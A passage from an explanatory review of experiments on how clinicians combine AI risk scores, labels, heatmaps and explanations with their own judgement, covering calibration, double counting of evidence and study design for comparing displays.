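In medicine, the finding is most relevant to students and to doctors who sometimes have to work without the software. It comes from a single session with online volunteers, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts or whether experienced pathologists, who may already be better calibrated, would benefit.

### Which results could apply to clinicians

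Clinicians often have information that the AI lacks, and this matters most for the loan result. Suppose a new label leads doctors to side with the AI in 20 more of every 100 disagreements about whether a patient has a disease. If the AI is right in 80 of the 100 and the doctors can't tell which, about 16 decisions become right and 4 become wrong. If the doctors have examined the patients and are right in 60 of the 100, the same label makes about 8 decisions right and 12 wrong.

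Dreyfuss and Hoong expect the first situation to become more common in medicine, because software built into electronic records can combine test results, images and history more systematically than a physician. That is less plausible at the bedside, where a doctor may notice that a patient is struggling to breathe before anyone has recorded it. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information from interviews that the AI cannot see.

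The loan specialists also had two advantages that clinicians usually lack. Their label always stated its cut-off, and the bonus made the same cut-off right for every applicant. Patients' treatment thresholds differ, so the poor results with cut-offs at 30 and 70 are at least as relevant to hospitals as the good result at 50.

The fact-checkers' situation was closer to a consultation, because they could look for their own evidence. Their results suggest that a clinical display could use three well-chosen percentages instead of exact ones with little loss. But, as in the dot and alarm experiments, the right threshold was always 50%, so exact percentages had less chance to help.

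## Experiments that showed clinicians the same AI in different forms

Most experiments with clinicians compare working with an AI to working without one. Only a few have shown clinicians the same AI's output in two or more forms, and in most of those the forms differed in several ways.

A review by Jackson and colleagues, covering papers from June 2013 to May 2025, suggests that there is little direct evidence. Of its 45 studies, 34 looked at the clinician's expertise, 19 at explanations of the AI's advice, and only two at the AI's certainty. One of those two used heart tracings and the other chest X-rays. Jackson and colleagues report that, in the X-ray study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, which is more relevant to the effect of explanations than to the effect of showing a number.

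The review also excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants. This removed 222 papers at the last stage of screening, more than any other criterion. Several of the most relevant comparisons of displays had only 10 to 17 readers, so the review does not cover them.

### Seven probabilities or one

The largest comparison concerns skin cancer. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. Participants looked at photographs of pigmented spots and chose one of seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. They answered first without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

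- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single figure from the same AI, the probability that the spot was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had found in a database
- the share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

With the AI's seven probabilities, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% (95% interval for the gain 11.5 to 15.2 points). Neither the single probability of malignancy nor the similar images improved accuracy. The human raters' seven percentages also improved it, so the benefit didn't depend on the figures coming from an AI.

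Both of the AI's numerical displays were graded, because Tschandl and colleagues dichotomised the list of diseases but still showed the score as a percentage. The result therefore can't show whether a number is better than a label, but it does show that a display helps little if it doesn't give clinicians the information their decision requires. For example, a doctor who has to name the disease can't tell from "84% malignant" whether the chance is 80% for melanoma and 2% for each of the other two malignant diagnoses, or 28% for each of the three.

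Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a single figure, such as the 84%, could be enough for a doctor deciding only whether to take a biopsy, but they didn't test this. They gave 11 dermatologists the seven probabilities for patients those dermatologists had treated earlier, without telling them that the patients were their own. For benign spots, the dermatologists switched from cutting the spot out to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions, with no increase in wrong switches for malignant spots. The seven probabilities can therefore also inform treatment decisions, though nobody compared them with the single figure for that purpose.

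Participants were no slower with the seven probabilities (4.6 seconds on average) than with the single figure (5.2 seconds) or without support (5.6 seconds).

The study did not compare showing all seven probabilities with showing only the name of the most likely diagnosis, so the gain could have come from the name alone. When participants changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the AI's first choice, which the name alone would also have shown them. But they switched more often when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than their own diagnosis, and when they kept a diagnosis the AI disagreed with, it was usually one the AI ranked second or third. This suggests that they used the rest of the list, but doesn't prove it, because a spot that looks clear-cut to the AI may also look clear-cut to a person on a second look.

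How much participants gained from the AI depended on their confidence, which the researchers inferred from how quickly participants answered. Participants changed 37.5% of their unsure diagnoses and 14.7% of their confident ones. Experts gained about 13 points when unsure and nothing when confident. The least experienced participants tended to accept the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs, even when they were confident.

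In a further test with 155 of the participants, Tschandl and colleagues rearranged the AI's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever its first choice was correct. The median participant had gained 9.5 points with the real probabilities, but lost 6.3 points with the altered ones compared with working alone. The altered probabilities affected participants at every level of experience.

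This was a hard test for a graded display. An AI's real mistakes often have lower probabilities than its correct answers, so an exact figure can give clinicians some warning. The rearrangement removed that warning by giving the wrong diagnosis a probability the AI had computed for the right one. The researchers also tested the altered output in only one format, so the loss can't be compared with what a single figure or a bare diagnosis would have caused.

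### Adding a score to a verdict

A much smaller experiment is more relevant to the choice between numbers and labels. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which contained one. They read the X-rays without AI and with three AI displays, with a four-week gap to reduce the effect of memory. The next table gives their area under the curve in each condition.

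| What the radiologist saw | Area under the curve | P value against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and marked image | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The two text displays differed only in whether they included a confidence score, which makes this the best-controlled comparison of its kind with clinicians. Radiologists did better without the score. However, the P values compare each display with no AI, so they don't establish that text alone was better than text with a score. Compared with no AI, performance fell by 0.05 with the score and rose by 0.05 without it, but only the rise was statistically significant. The radiologists probably varied much more in how they responded to the score, and with ten of them, one or two could have pulled the average down.

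Tang and colleagues' result, like that of the face-matching experiment, is a reason to doubt that adding a score to a verdict helps. But they didn't show radiologists the score by itself, so the study doesn't establish how they would have done with it.

*Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (Noriega, Meizner and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with photographs of the retina. Seventeen ophthalmologists training as retina specialists in Mexico City each judged 45 photographs, half of which, on average, showed diabetic damage that called for referral to a specialist. They judged 15 without the AI, 15 with its answer ("referable" or "nonreferable"), and 15 with its answer, its confidence level and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced it.

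| Who judged, and with what | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Doctors with the AI's answer | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Doctors with answer, confidence and heatmap | 91.5% | 79.0% |
| AI alone | 95.2% | 90.0% |

With the fuller display, doctors raised more false alarms than doctors alone or the AI alone. In the international set that Noriega and colleagues used to test the software, about 8% of photographs warranted referral. If that rate held among 1,000 people and the doctors' error rates stayed the same, they would needlessly refer about 98 people with the plain answer and 193 with the fuller display. Of the 80 people who needed referral, they would miss 5 with the plain answer and 7 with the fuller display.

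There were roughly 13 false alarms in 121 photographs with one AI display and roughly 29 in 136 with the other. The displays alternated at random, so practice can't easily explain the difference. If every judgement were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. That figure is approximate because the same doctors and photographs appear many times.

The comparison with unaided reading is weaker because every doctor judged the first 15 photographs without AI, so some of the later improvement could come from practice with the task and the screen.

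Noriega and colleagues also report their main result inconsistently. In the abstract, they say sensitivity rose from 87.3% to 93.3% when doctors saw the AI's answer (p = 0.05). In the introduction, they call the same measure specificity and swap the figures, so that doctors score 93.3% alone and 87.3% with the AI, but they still describe this as an improvement. In the results section, they give the same two figures and p value for a comparison between unaided doctors and the AI alone. The averages in that section agree with the abstract, but it is unclear which comparison the p value belongs to.

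The confidence bar and heatmap always appeared together, so either could have caused the extra false alarms. The heatmap marked features that pointed towards referral, so it may have drawn attention to harmless spots in healthy eyes. The confidence bar is also a plausible cause, since some doctors called it confusing but found the heatmap useful. The paper describes the confidence value both as confidence in the AI's answer and as confidence that the eye needs referral. For a healthy eye with a score of 0.10, the first would be 90% and the second 10%. A doctor who confused the two would read a confident "nonreferable" as a doubtful one.

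### Heatmaps without the confidence bar

The heatmap looks less harmful in an earlier experiment on the same disease. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs on a five-point scale of severity. They read some without help, some with the AI's predictions and some with the predictions and a heatmap. Both AI displays showed the predictions as a histogram across the five grades, not as a dichotomised category.

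For moderate or worse disease, the ophthalmologists were right 79% of the time unaided, 88% with the histogram and 89% with both the histogram and the heatmap, according to a summary by the trade site Ophthalmology 360. Specificity stayed high in all three conditions. Health Imaging reported that retina specialists who saw the AI's predictions did better than both unaided readers and the AI alone, so they weren't simply copying it.

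*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of the field, notes that readers were less accurate for patients without retinopathy when they had the AI's assistance than when they did not.

Adding a heatmap changed little in Sayres and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show that the confidence bar caused the false alarms in Mexico. The two teams used different methods to produce their heatmaps, and Sayres and colleagues' readers had many more photographs on which to learn what the colours meant than the doctors in Mexico, who saw only 15 with the fuller display. Sayres and colleagues' readers slowed down at first when they had the AI's help and then sped up, most of all with the heatmap. The study also had no display that gave a grade without its distribution, so its nine-point gain isn't evidence that numbers work better than categories.

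### Showing the heatmap first and the verdict later

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) revealed the AI's output in stages. Each of the 94 participants (54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones) judged three X-ray examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder region from a pool of 21. For each image, participants said whether anything was wrong, saw a heatmap and answered again. After all the images, they saw the AI's verdict for the whole examination and its certainty as a percentage, then gave a final answer.

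The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Rainey and colleagues chose it partly to see how people respond to a system that does well in the laboratory but badly in a clinic.

| Share of correct answers | Before AI | After heatmap | After verdict and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

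The table may overstate how much more the verdict helped than the heatmap, because the last column isn't comparable with the other two. Participants gave the first two answers about single images and the last about a whole examination of two or more images. A fracture may show clearly from one angle and hardly at all from another, so the final question could be easier even without an AI. Participants had also answered that question just before they saw the verdict, with all the images in front of them. That answer would have been the right baseline, but the researchers left it out of their analysis.

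The fixed order also meant that participants saw the heatmaps before the verdict, so the last column measures the combined effect of everything they had seen. Nobody saw a verdict without a percentage, so the experiment can't show what the percentage added.

The percentage was misleading on at least one examination, where the AI missed an abnormality and put its certainty at 99.3%. On another, it raised a false alarm at 65% certainty, a lower figure that a careful reader might have taken as a warning. The AI's mistakes hurt students more than qualified radiographers. Students lost 9.6 points from first answer to last, compared with 4.3 for radiographers.

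### A certainty figure chosen at random

*SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019), a study that Jackson and colleagues include, surveyed doctors, nurses and ambulance staff about 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs). The 91 participants judged whether each ECG showed a STEMI, a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A third of the ECGs did. Most ECGs came with a "computer certainty index" for STEMI, shown as a percentage and on a scale in words. The researchers had invented the percentages, drawing them at random from a low, medium or high range.

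The paper concludes that having an index improved accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.063, but its counts show the opposite. Participants got 1,868 of 2,535 readings right with an index (74%) and, by subtraction from the total, 574 of 727 without one (79%), which is an odds ratio of about 0.75. The paper's separate results for each range point the same way. Converting their odds ratios into percentages gives the following:

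| Certainty index for STEMI | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | about 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | about 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | about 65% |

Only the drop with a high index was clearly statistically significant. Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low index made people look harder at the tracing. A simpler explanation is that people followed the index. Two thirds of the tracings showed no STEMI, so a low index usually pointed to the right answer and a high one often pointed to the wrong one.

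Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the tracings shown without an index may have been easier. There were 727 readings without an index, almost exactly eight for each of 91 people, which suggests that everybody saw the same eight tracings without one. The study also had no group who saw only a category, so it can show at most that clinicians respond to a percentage with a verbal scale beside it.

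### Newer studies, and what clinicians say they want

Researchers still publish studies that test only one display. *Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) evaluated software that measures how much of the supporting tissue in a breast is glandular. Four radiologists graded 150 images without the software, then again with it four weeks later. The screen showed the exact percentage, one of four categories and a "low" or "high" label together. Agreement with the experts' grades rose by an average of 18.0 points for the two junior radiologists and 12.3 for the two senior ones, but any of the three outputs could have been responsible.

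The software's errors illustrate what an exact value could add. Its percentage was off by only 3.9 points on average, yet it chose the wrong category for 33 of the 150 women, nearly always a neighbouring one. It put 26 of the 36 women who belonged in the top category into a lower one. A radiologist who sees "73%" beside "category 3" can tell that the estimate is just under the 75% cut-off, which the category alone doesn't show. It is unknown whether the radiologists used the percentage this way.

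A reader study on ear disease from the same month, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, did the reverse and showed its 13 clinicians only diagnoses, which the software derived by averaging the probabilities of five models. They too worked first without the AI and then, three months later, with it. Other researchers vary how software marks a suspicious area. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, for example, compares heatmaps with outlines on chest X-rays. None of these three studies randomly assigned clinicians to see a number or a category.

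Clinicians give differing answers when asked what they would like. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), one radiologist reported trusting the AI more when it shows confidence levels, and another participant accepted numbers, "but not too much". In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), radiologists doing a simulated lung-nodule task found predictive values hard to interpret and suggested bar graphs.

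Preferences are also a poor guide to performance. Eight of the ten radiologists in Tang and colleagues' study preferred the display with text, score and marked image, although as a group they did best with text alone. Many of the loan specialists also chose a display other than the one they had performed best with.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Researchers would need four groups of clinicians, all working on the same cases with the same AI, to separate the effect of showing a number from that of showing a verdict. For the woman with a possible embolism, the groups would see the following.

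| | No verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **No number** | Her record only | "High risk" |
| **Number** | "62%" | "High risk, 62%" |

Comparing "62%" with "High risk" answers the main question, and the fourth group shows whether adding a number changes the effect of the category. The messages should appear in the same place and the same type, with no heatmap and no instruction to order a scan. The researchers should tell all three groups with AI beforehand how accurate it is and what the cut-off is. They should also check the AI's calibration on similar patients, because poor calibration would put the number at an unfair disadvantage.

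An experiment should test more than one cut-off, because the label helped loan specialists at a cut-off of 50 but did not help at 30 or 70. Some clinicians who see a two-category label should therefore have a well-placed cut-off and others a badly placed one. Adding a group that sees four bands would show whether any harm comes from categories in general or from having only two.

Researchers should randomly assign each clinician one display to use throughout. A doctor who used several might learn from the percentages what "high" usually means and apply that knowledge when she sees only the category. It would also help to have only half of each group commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output. Researchers need those initial answers to measure over-reliance, but giving them may make clinicians less willing to change their minds.

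The cases should include pairs of patients who have the same score but different treatment thresholds. The laboratory experiments had no such pairs. For example, two patients might both have a 30% risk of embolism, but only one has had a recent bleed that makes blood thinners dangerous. Researchers would have to use each patient's threshold to weigh missed disease against needless treatment when scoring the decisions.

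An experiment should use the AI's real mistakes, with the scores it actually gave, because exact scores can help doctors spot wrong answers only if those answers tend to have less extreme scores. It also needs enough mistakes to detect a difference between displays. Suppose doctors accept 30% of wrong answers with one display and 20% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 290 decisions on wrong answers for each display, if all decisions are independent. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. If the AI is right four times in five, a doctor who judges 50 cases meets ten wrong answers. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between each doctor's decisions then raises the number needed to about 550, or about 55 doctors for each display. By comparison, 10 radiologists used all of Tang and colleagues' displays.

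## How a displayed value combines with the clinician's own assessment

A doctor who sees an AI estimate of "62%" usually has her own estimate, and the two may rest partly on the same facts. For example, both may already account for the patient's age. To combine the estimates correctly, she needs to know what the AI's figure adds to what she has already considered, which neither a percentage nor a label shows directly.

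### Counting the same evidence twice

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man who smokes sees his GP about a cough that has lasted six weeks. Among all patients with such a cough, 4% have lung cancer (odds of 1 to 24). His age and smoking together multiply the odds by 4, to 1 to 6 (14%). The GP then notices that the man's fingertips are swollen (clubbing), which doubles the odds to 1 to 3 (25%).

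An AI system computes the patient's risk from his record. It also uses his age and smoking, but has no information about his fingertips. It does have a blood test that the GP hasn't looked at, which shows a raised platelet count and multiplies the odds by 3. Together with his age and smoking, this raises the odds from 1:24 to 1:2, and the AI displays "33%".

The blood test is the only thing in that figure that is new to the GP. She should multiply her own odds by 3, which gives 1 to 1, or 50%. If she treats the whole figure as new evidence, she is double counting. The AI's figure is 12 times the starting odds, and multiplying her own odds by 12 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. (These sums assume that the blood test, the fingertips, and age and smoking are unrelated to one another, both among people with cancer and among people without it.)

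Double counting can also move the GP's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the platelet count is normal, which halves the odds. The AI then displays 8%, and the GP should lower her estimate to 14%. But 8% is still twice the usual risk for such a cough, so if she treats it as new evidence, she doubles her odds and raises her estimate to 40%.

| | Raised platelets | Normal platelets |
|---|---|---|
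| GP's estimate before seeing the AI | 25% | 25% |
| AI's figure | 33% | 8% |
| Correct estimate, adding only the blood test | 50% | 14% |
| Estimate if she treats the AI's whole figure as new | 80% | 40% |
| Average of her estimate and the AI's | 29% | 16% |

Averaging the two figures works well in one case but badly in the case with raised platelets. There, the correct answer is higher than both figures because the GP and the AI each have evidence that the other lacks. The GP would need a weight of advice of 3 to reach it, although researchers usually treat 1 as the maximum.

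A category can make the overlap harder to see. If the system labels every risk above 5% "high", this patient is "high" with either blood result, so the GP learns nothing new from the label and should stay at 25%. But if she has read that the label is five times as common in patients with lung cancer as in those without it, and applies that ratio to her own odds, she would move to 63%. With a cut-off at 10%, the label would depend on the blood result, and for this patient it would be as informative as the percentage.

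The percentage at least lets the doctor correct for evidence she has already counted. If she knows that age and smoking alone give 14%, she can infer that a displayed 33% includes further evidence for cancer and a displayed 8% includes evidence against it. Few doctors would know the 14% figure, however. A display that listed the factors with their weights ("age and smoking × 4, platelets × 3") would let her drop the ones she had already counted. If it listed only their names, she would know there was some overlap but not how much.

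### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether professionals make this mistake. Two of the four researchers also ran the separate fact-checking experiment. The team recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each finding, or both.

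The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The researchers told the radiologists that the model used only the image, and showed them 50 examples of its output. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read each X-ray once. In the second, 33 read the same 60 X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same image. In the third, 35 read 50 X-rays without the AI and then again with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

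The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and the best statistical combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they became no more accurate, whereas the clinical history reduced their error by 4.0%.

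The AI had no net effect on radiologists' performance because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI's probability for a finding was very low and got worse when it was in the middle of the range. Their performance also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and worsened when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

Part of the explanation is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own, so a likelihood ratio of 10 from the AI had the effect of a ratio of 1.8. But underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some answers worse, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct probability than if she had ignored the AI.

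The researchers therefore compared models with and without double counting. In the best-fitting model, radiologists underweighted the AI and treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both assessments used the same X-ray. Of the models compared in detail, only this one reproduced the harm from middling probabilities. The next table groups the readings by how ignoring this overlap would affect a radiologist who otherwise updated correctly. Error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

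| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error with the AI | Change if she had updated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than she should | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The radiologists' actual changes follow the pattern that double counting would produce. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers couldn't observe what each radiologist saw in an image and had to estimate the correct update from the probabilities she gave without the AI. They also hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis. They did rule out one alternative, that radiologists report whichever probability is higher to avoid blame for a missed finding, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there.

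*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, also finds this underweighting.

Under-reliance and double counting can partly offset each other. If the GP in the lung cancer example double counted but also used the radiologists' exponents, she would reach 42% with raised platelets, fairly close to the correct 50%. With normal platelets she would reach 31%, when the correct figure is 14%. If she were persuaded to give the AI its full weight but not told about the overlap, she would reach 80% with raised platelets and 40% with normal ones. A label that makes doctors follow the AI more closely could therefore correct their under-reliance but increase their double counting. The radiologists all saw probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether a label would have this effect.

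Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should leave most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own assessment, many more cases would be worth giving to both together. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, has since argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

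Overlap between the aid's evidence and the person's own did less harm in a 2022 laboratory study, in which participants judged numerical signals with and without an automated aid. The aid's observations were correlated with the participants' own in one group but not in the other. Both groups used the aid about equally efficiently, and the contingent cut-off model described both. This may be because an aid with overlapping evidence adds less information, so the right adjustment is smaller and people who habitually move their cut-off too little come closer to it. That would not protect someone who moves in the wrong direction, as happened in nearly a quarter of the radiologists' readings.

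### How far GPs moved towards a cancer risk

The GPs in the bowel cancer experiment had an easier problem, because Pálfi and colleagues described the patients using only facts that the algorithm, QCancer, also uses. The GPs therefore had no evidence of their own to add, and if QCancer is accurate, they should have replaced their estimates with its figures. On average, they moved their estimates only 54% of the way towards those figures.

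Most GPs seem to have treated the algorithm's figure as a second opinion, which they could adopt, ignore or average with their own. The screen may have encouraged this by showing both estimates in the same form, as a number of patients out of 100. The GPs didn't seem to double count in the way the radiologists did. A GP who treated the figure as fresh evidence would often have moved past it, or away from it if she had started too high, but only about 3% of responses did either.

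Some theories of persuasion predict that people reject advice that is far from their own view. In an earlier interview study, experienced GPs said they ignored a cancer algorithm when it conflicted with their judgement. The experiment found little sign of this. On average, GPs' first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the algorithm's, and GPs then moved 10.2 points towards it. They moved further when the disagreement was larger. Each extra point of disagreement added about 0.8 points of movement when the two figures were close, and about 0.6 when they were 40 points apart.

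Before seeing the algorithm's estimate, each GP gave the narrowest range that they were almost certain contained the right figure. GPs with narrower ranges, who were surer of their estimates, changed them less. After they saw the algorithm's estimate, the GPs' average range shrank from 18.5 points to 16.0, and it tended to shrink more when the algorithm's estimate was close to the GP's first one. Agreement can reasonably reassure a GP that she has weighed the facts properly, but it isn't further evidence about the patient, since both estimates came from the same facts.

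A weight of 54% is high by the standards of this research. The review *Advice taking in medical decision making* (2026) calls the tendency to favour one's own judgement over advice one of the field's most consistent findings. The source of the advice may also affect how much weight it gets. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

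The GPs' decisions changed much less than their estimates. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, analysed the referral decisions from the same experiment. After seeing the algorithm, GPs changed how inclined they were to refer the patient urgently in 26% of responses, but switched between referring and not referring in only 3%. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, uses a referral threshold of 3% cancer risk. The share of decisions consistent with that threshold rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, counting "uncertain" as inconsistent.

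One reason is that even a large change in an estimate may not cross the 3% referral threshold. When GPs became less inclined to refer, their estimates had fallen from 22.6% to 7.6% on average, while the algorithm's figure averaged 3.5%. At 7.6%, a GP applying the threshold would still refer. Many GPs may not have known about the threshold, since only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it. A label with that cut-off would have supplied the information, but all the GPs saw numbers.

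The odds that GPs changed their inclination to refer were also about three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote that a low figure "doesn't really influence" the answer but a high one does. This is understandable, since a missed cancer is worse than a needless referral. But a threshold as low as 3% already allows for that difference, so a GP who applies it and also discounts low figures allows for it twice.

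Habit may be another reason why a display that changes a doctor's estimate could still have little effect on what she does. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that each physician's inclination to refer is fairly stable.

### Showing the factors behind a score

SHAP values are the usual way to list contributing factors. They give each input a share of the difference between the patient's score and the average score. To calculate an input's share, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when that input is added.

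For the patient with raised platelets, the score starts at 4%. Adding age and smoking first raises it by 10 points, and adding them after the platelet count raises it by 22. Their SHAP value is the average, 16 points. The platelet count's SHAP value is 13 points, and the two values add up to the 29-point rise from 4% to 33%.

This shows the GP that more than half of the rise comes from facts she has already counted, but not how to use the rest. If she adds the 13 points to her own 25%, she gets 38%, when the correct answer is 50%. The values would combine correctly with her estimate if the software computed them on the logarithm of the odds, where multiplying becomes adding, but a doctor can't easily do that sum in her head. She also can't easily separate factors that tend to occur together, such as smoking and chronic lung disease, because the method divides their contribution between them.

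In 2025, researchers compared three displays with clinicians: the AI's result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians moved furthest towards the AI's advice with the clinical explanation and least with the result alone. Moving further is an improvement only if they had been giving the advice too little weight. A clinician who used the SHAP values to avoid counting the same evidence twice would sometimes move less, and this would count as a failure on a measure of acceptance.

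Explanations did not improve accuracy when Xu and colleagues tested primary care physicians and lay people on photographs of skin conditions (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap, or an explanation written by a large language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

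According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation may not have reduced accuracy, but the result gives no reason to expect it to improve accuracy. However, physicians who read the explanations became better at knowing when they were right.

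The lack of a gain may be due to the task. A doctor looking at a mole can already see its irregular border, so an explanation that mentions the border gives her no new evidence about the patient. Listing factors is more likely to help when the AI draws on a long record, because the list can direct her to something she has missed, such as a blood result she hasn't read.

### Before or after a first judgement

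Some researchers recommend that doctors make their own judgement before the AI's output appears. This keeps their evidence separate from the AI's and lets them notice when the two conflict. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

There is evidence for both effects. An earlier version of Xu and colleagues' paper reports that physicians and lay people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong.

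These findings are compatible, because anything that makes doctors agree with the AI less often, whether the AI is right or wrong, prevents some errors and causes others. Whether asking doctors for a first answer helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. The same is true of a label that raises agreement.

Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that GPs might have relied on the algorithm more, and changed more referrals, if they hadn't had to give their own risk estimate first. The study had no group that saw the algorithm's output immediately, so they couldn't test this.

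Agarwal and colleagues used both orders. In two of their designs, the AI's probabilities appeared with the X-ray. In the third, they appeared only after the radiologist had read all the X-rays without them. The average error across all readings was similar in the three designs, between 21 and 23 percentage points. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of order, because each design used different radiologists and those in the third had always read an X-ray once before they saw the AI's output for it.

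Whether a doctor sees the AI output before or after making her own assessment could also change which display works best. If she has already settled on 25%, she can compare it directly with "33%", but she can't tell from "high" whether the AI's estimate differs from hers. If she sees the output first, either display could influence what she looks for. An experiment to test this would have to vary both the order and the display.

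### When a calibrated probability still misleads

Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can be hard to use when it draws on some of the same information as the doctor's own assessment. A calibrated 40% is an average over all patients given that figure, including some who worry the doctor and some who don't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a higher percentage can mean a lower risk once the doctor takes her own view into account.

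The next table gives an invented example with 200 patients.

| AI's figure | Doctor's own view | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Not worried | 70 | 13 | 19% |
| 40% | Worried | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| 60% | Not worried | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 60% | Worried | 80 | 48 | 60% |

The AI is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients at 40% are ill and 60 of the 100 at 60%. The doctor's judgement is also informative, because 68% of the patients who worry her are ill, compared with 28% of the others. But among the patients who worry her, those at 40% are ill more often than those at 60%.

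This could happen if she worries about the patients at 60% because of facts that are also in the record, so her worry adds no information to the AI's figure. When the record looks more reassuring and she is still worried, she has probably noticed something that isn't in it, such as how hard the patient is breathing.

With a treatment threshold of 70%, she should treat only the 30 patients who worry her and have a figure of 40%, which would seem perverse to most doctors. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person follows a monotone rule: if she treats a patient at 40%, she also treats one at 60% who worries her just as much. Under such a rule, she can treat those 30 only if she also treats the 80 who worry her at 60%. Only 68% of these 110 patients are ill, and only 60% of the 80 are, so both groups fall below the threshold. Her best option is to treat nobody, which leaves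 27 ill patients without a treatment they should have had.

Replacing the percentages with a single label for both groups wouldn't help, because the clinician would again see only that 68% of the patients who worry her are ill. A better model of the same record wouldn't help either, because the proof covers even an AI whose figure is exactly the true probability given everything in its data. The theorem proves that there are infinitely many such cases, but it doesn't show how common they are in medicine.

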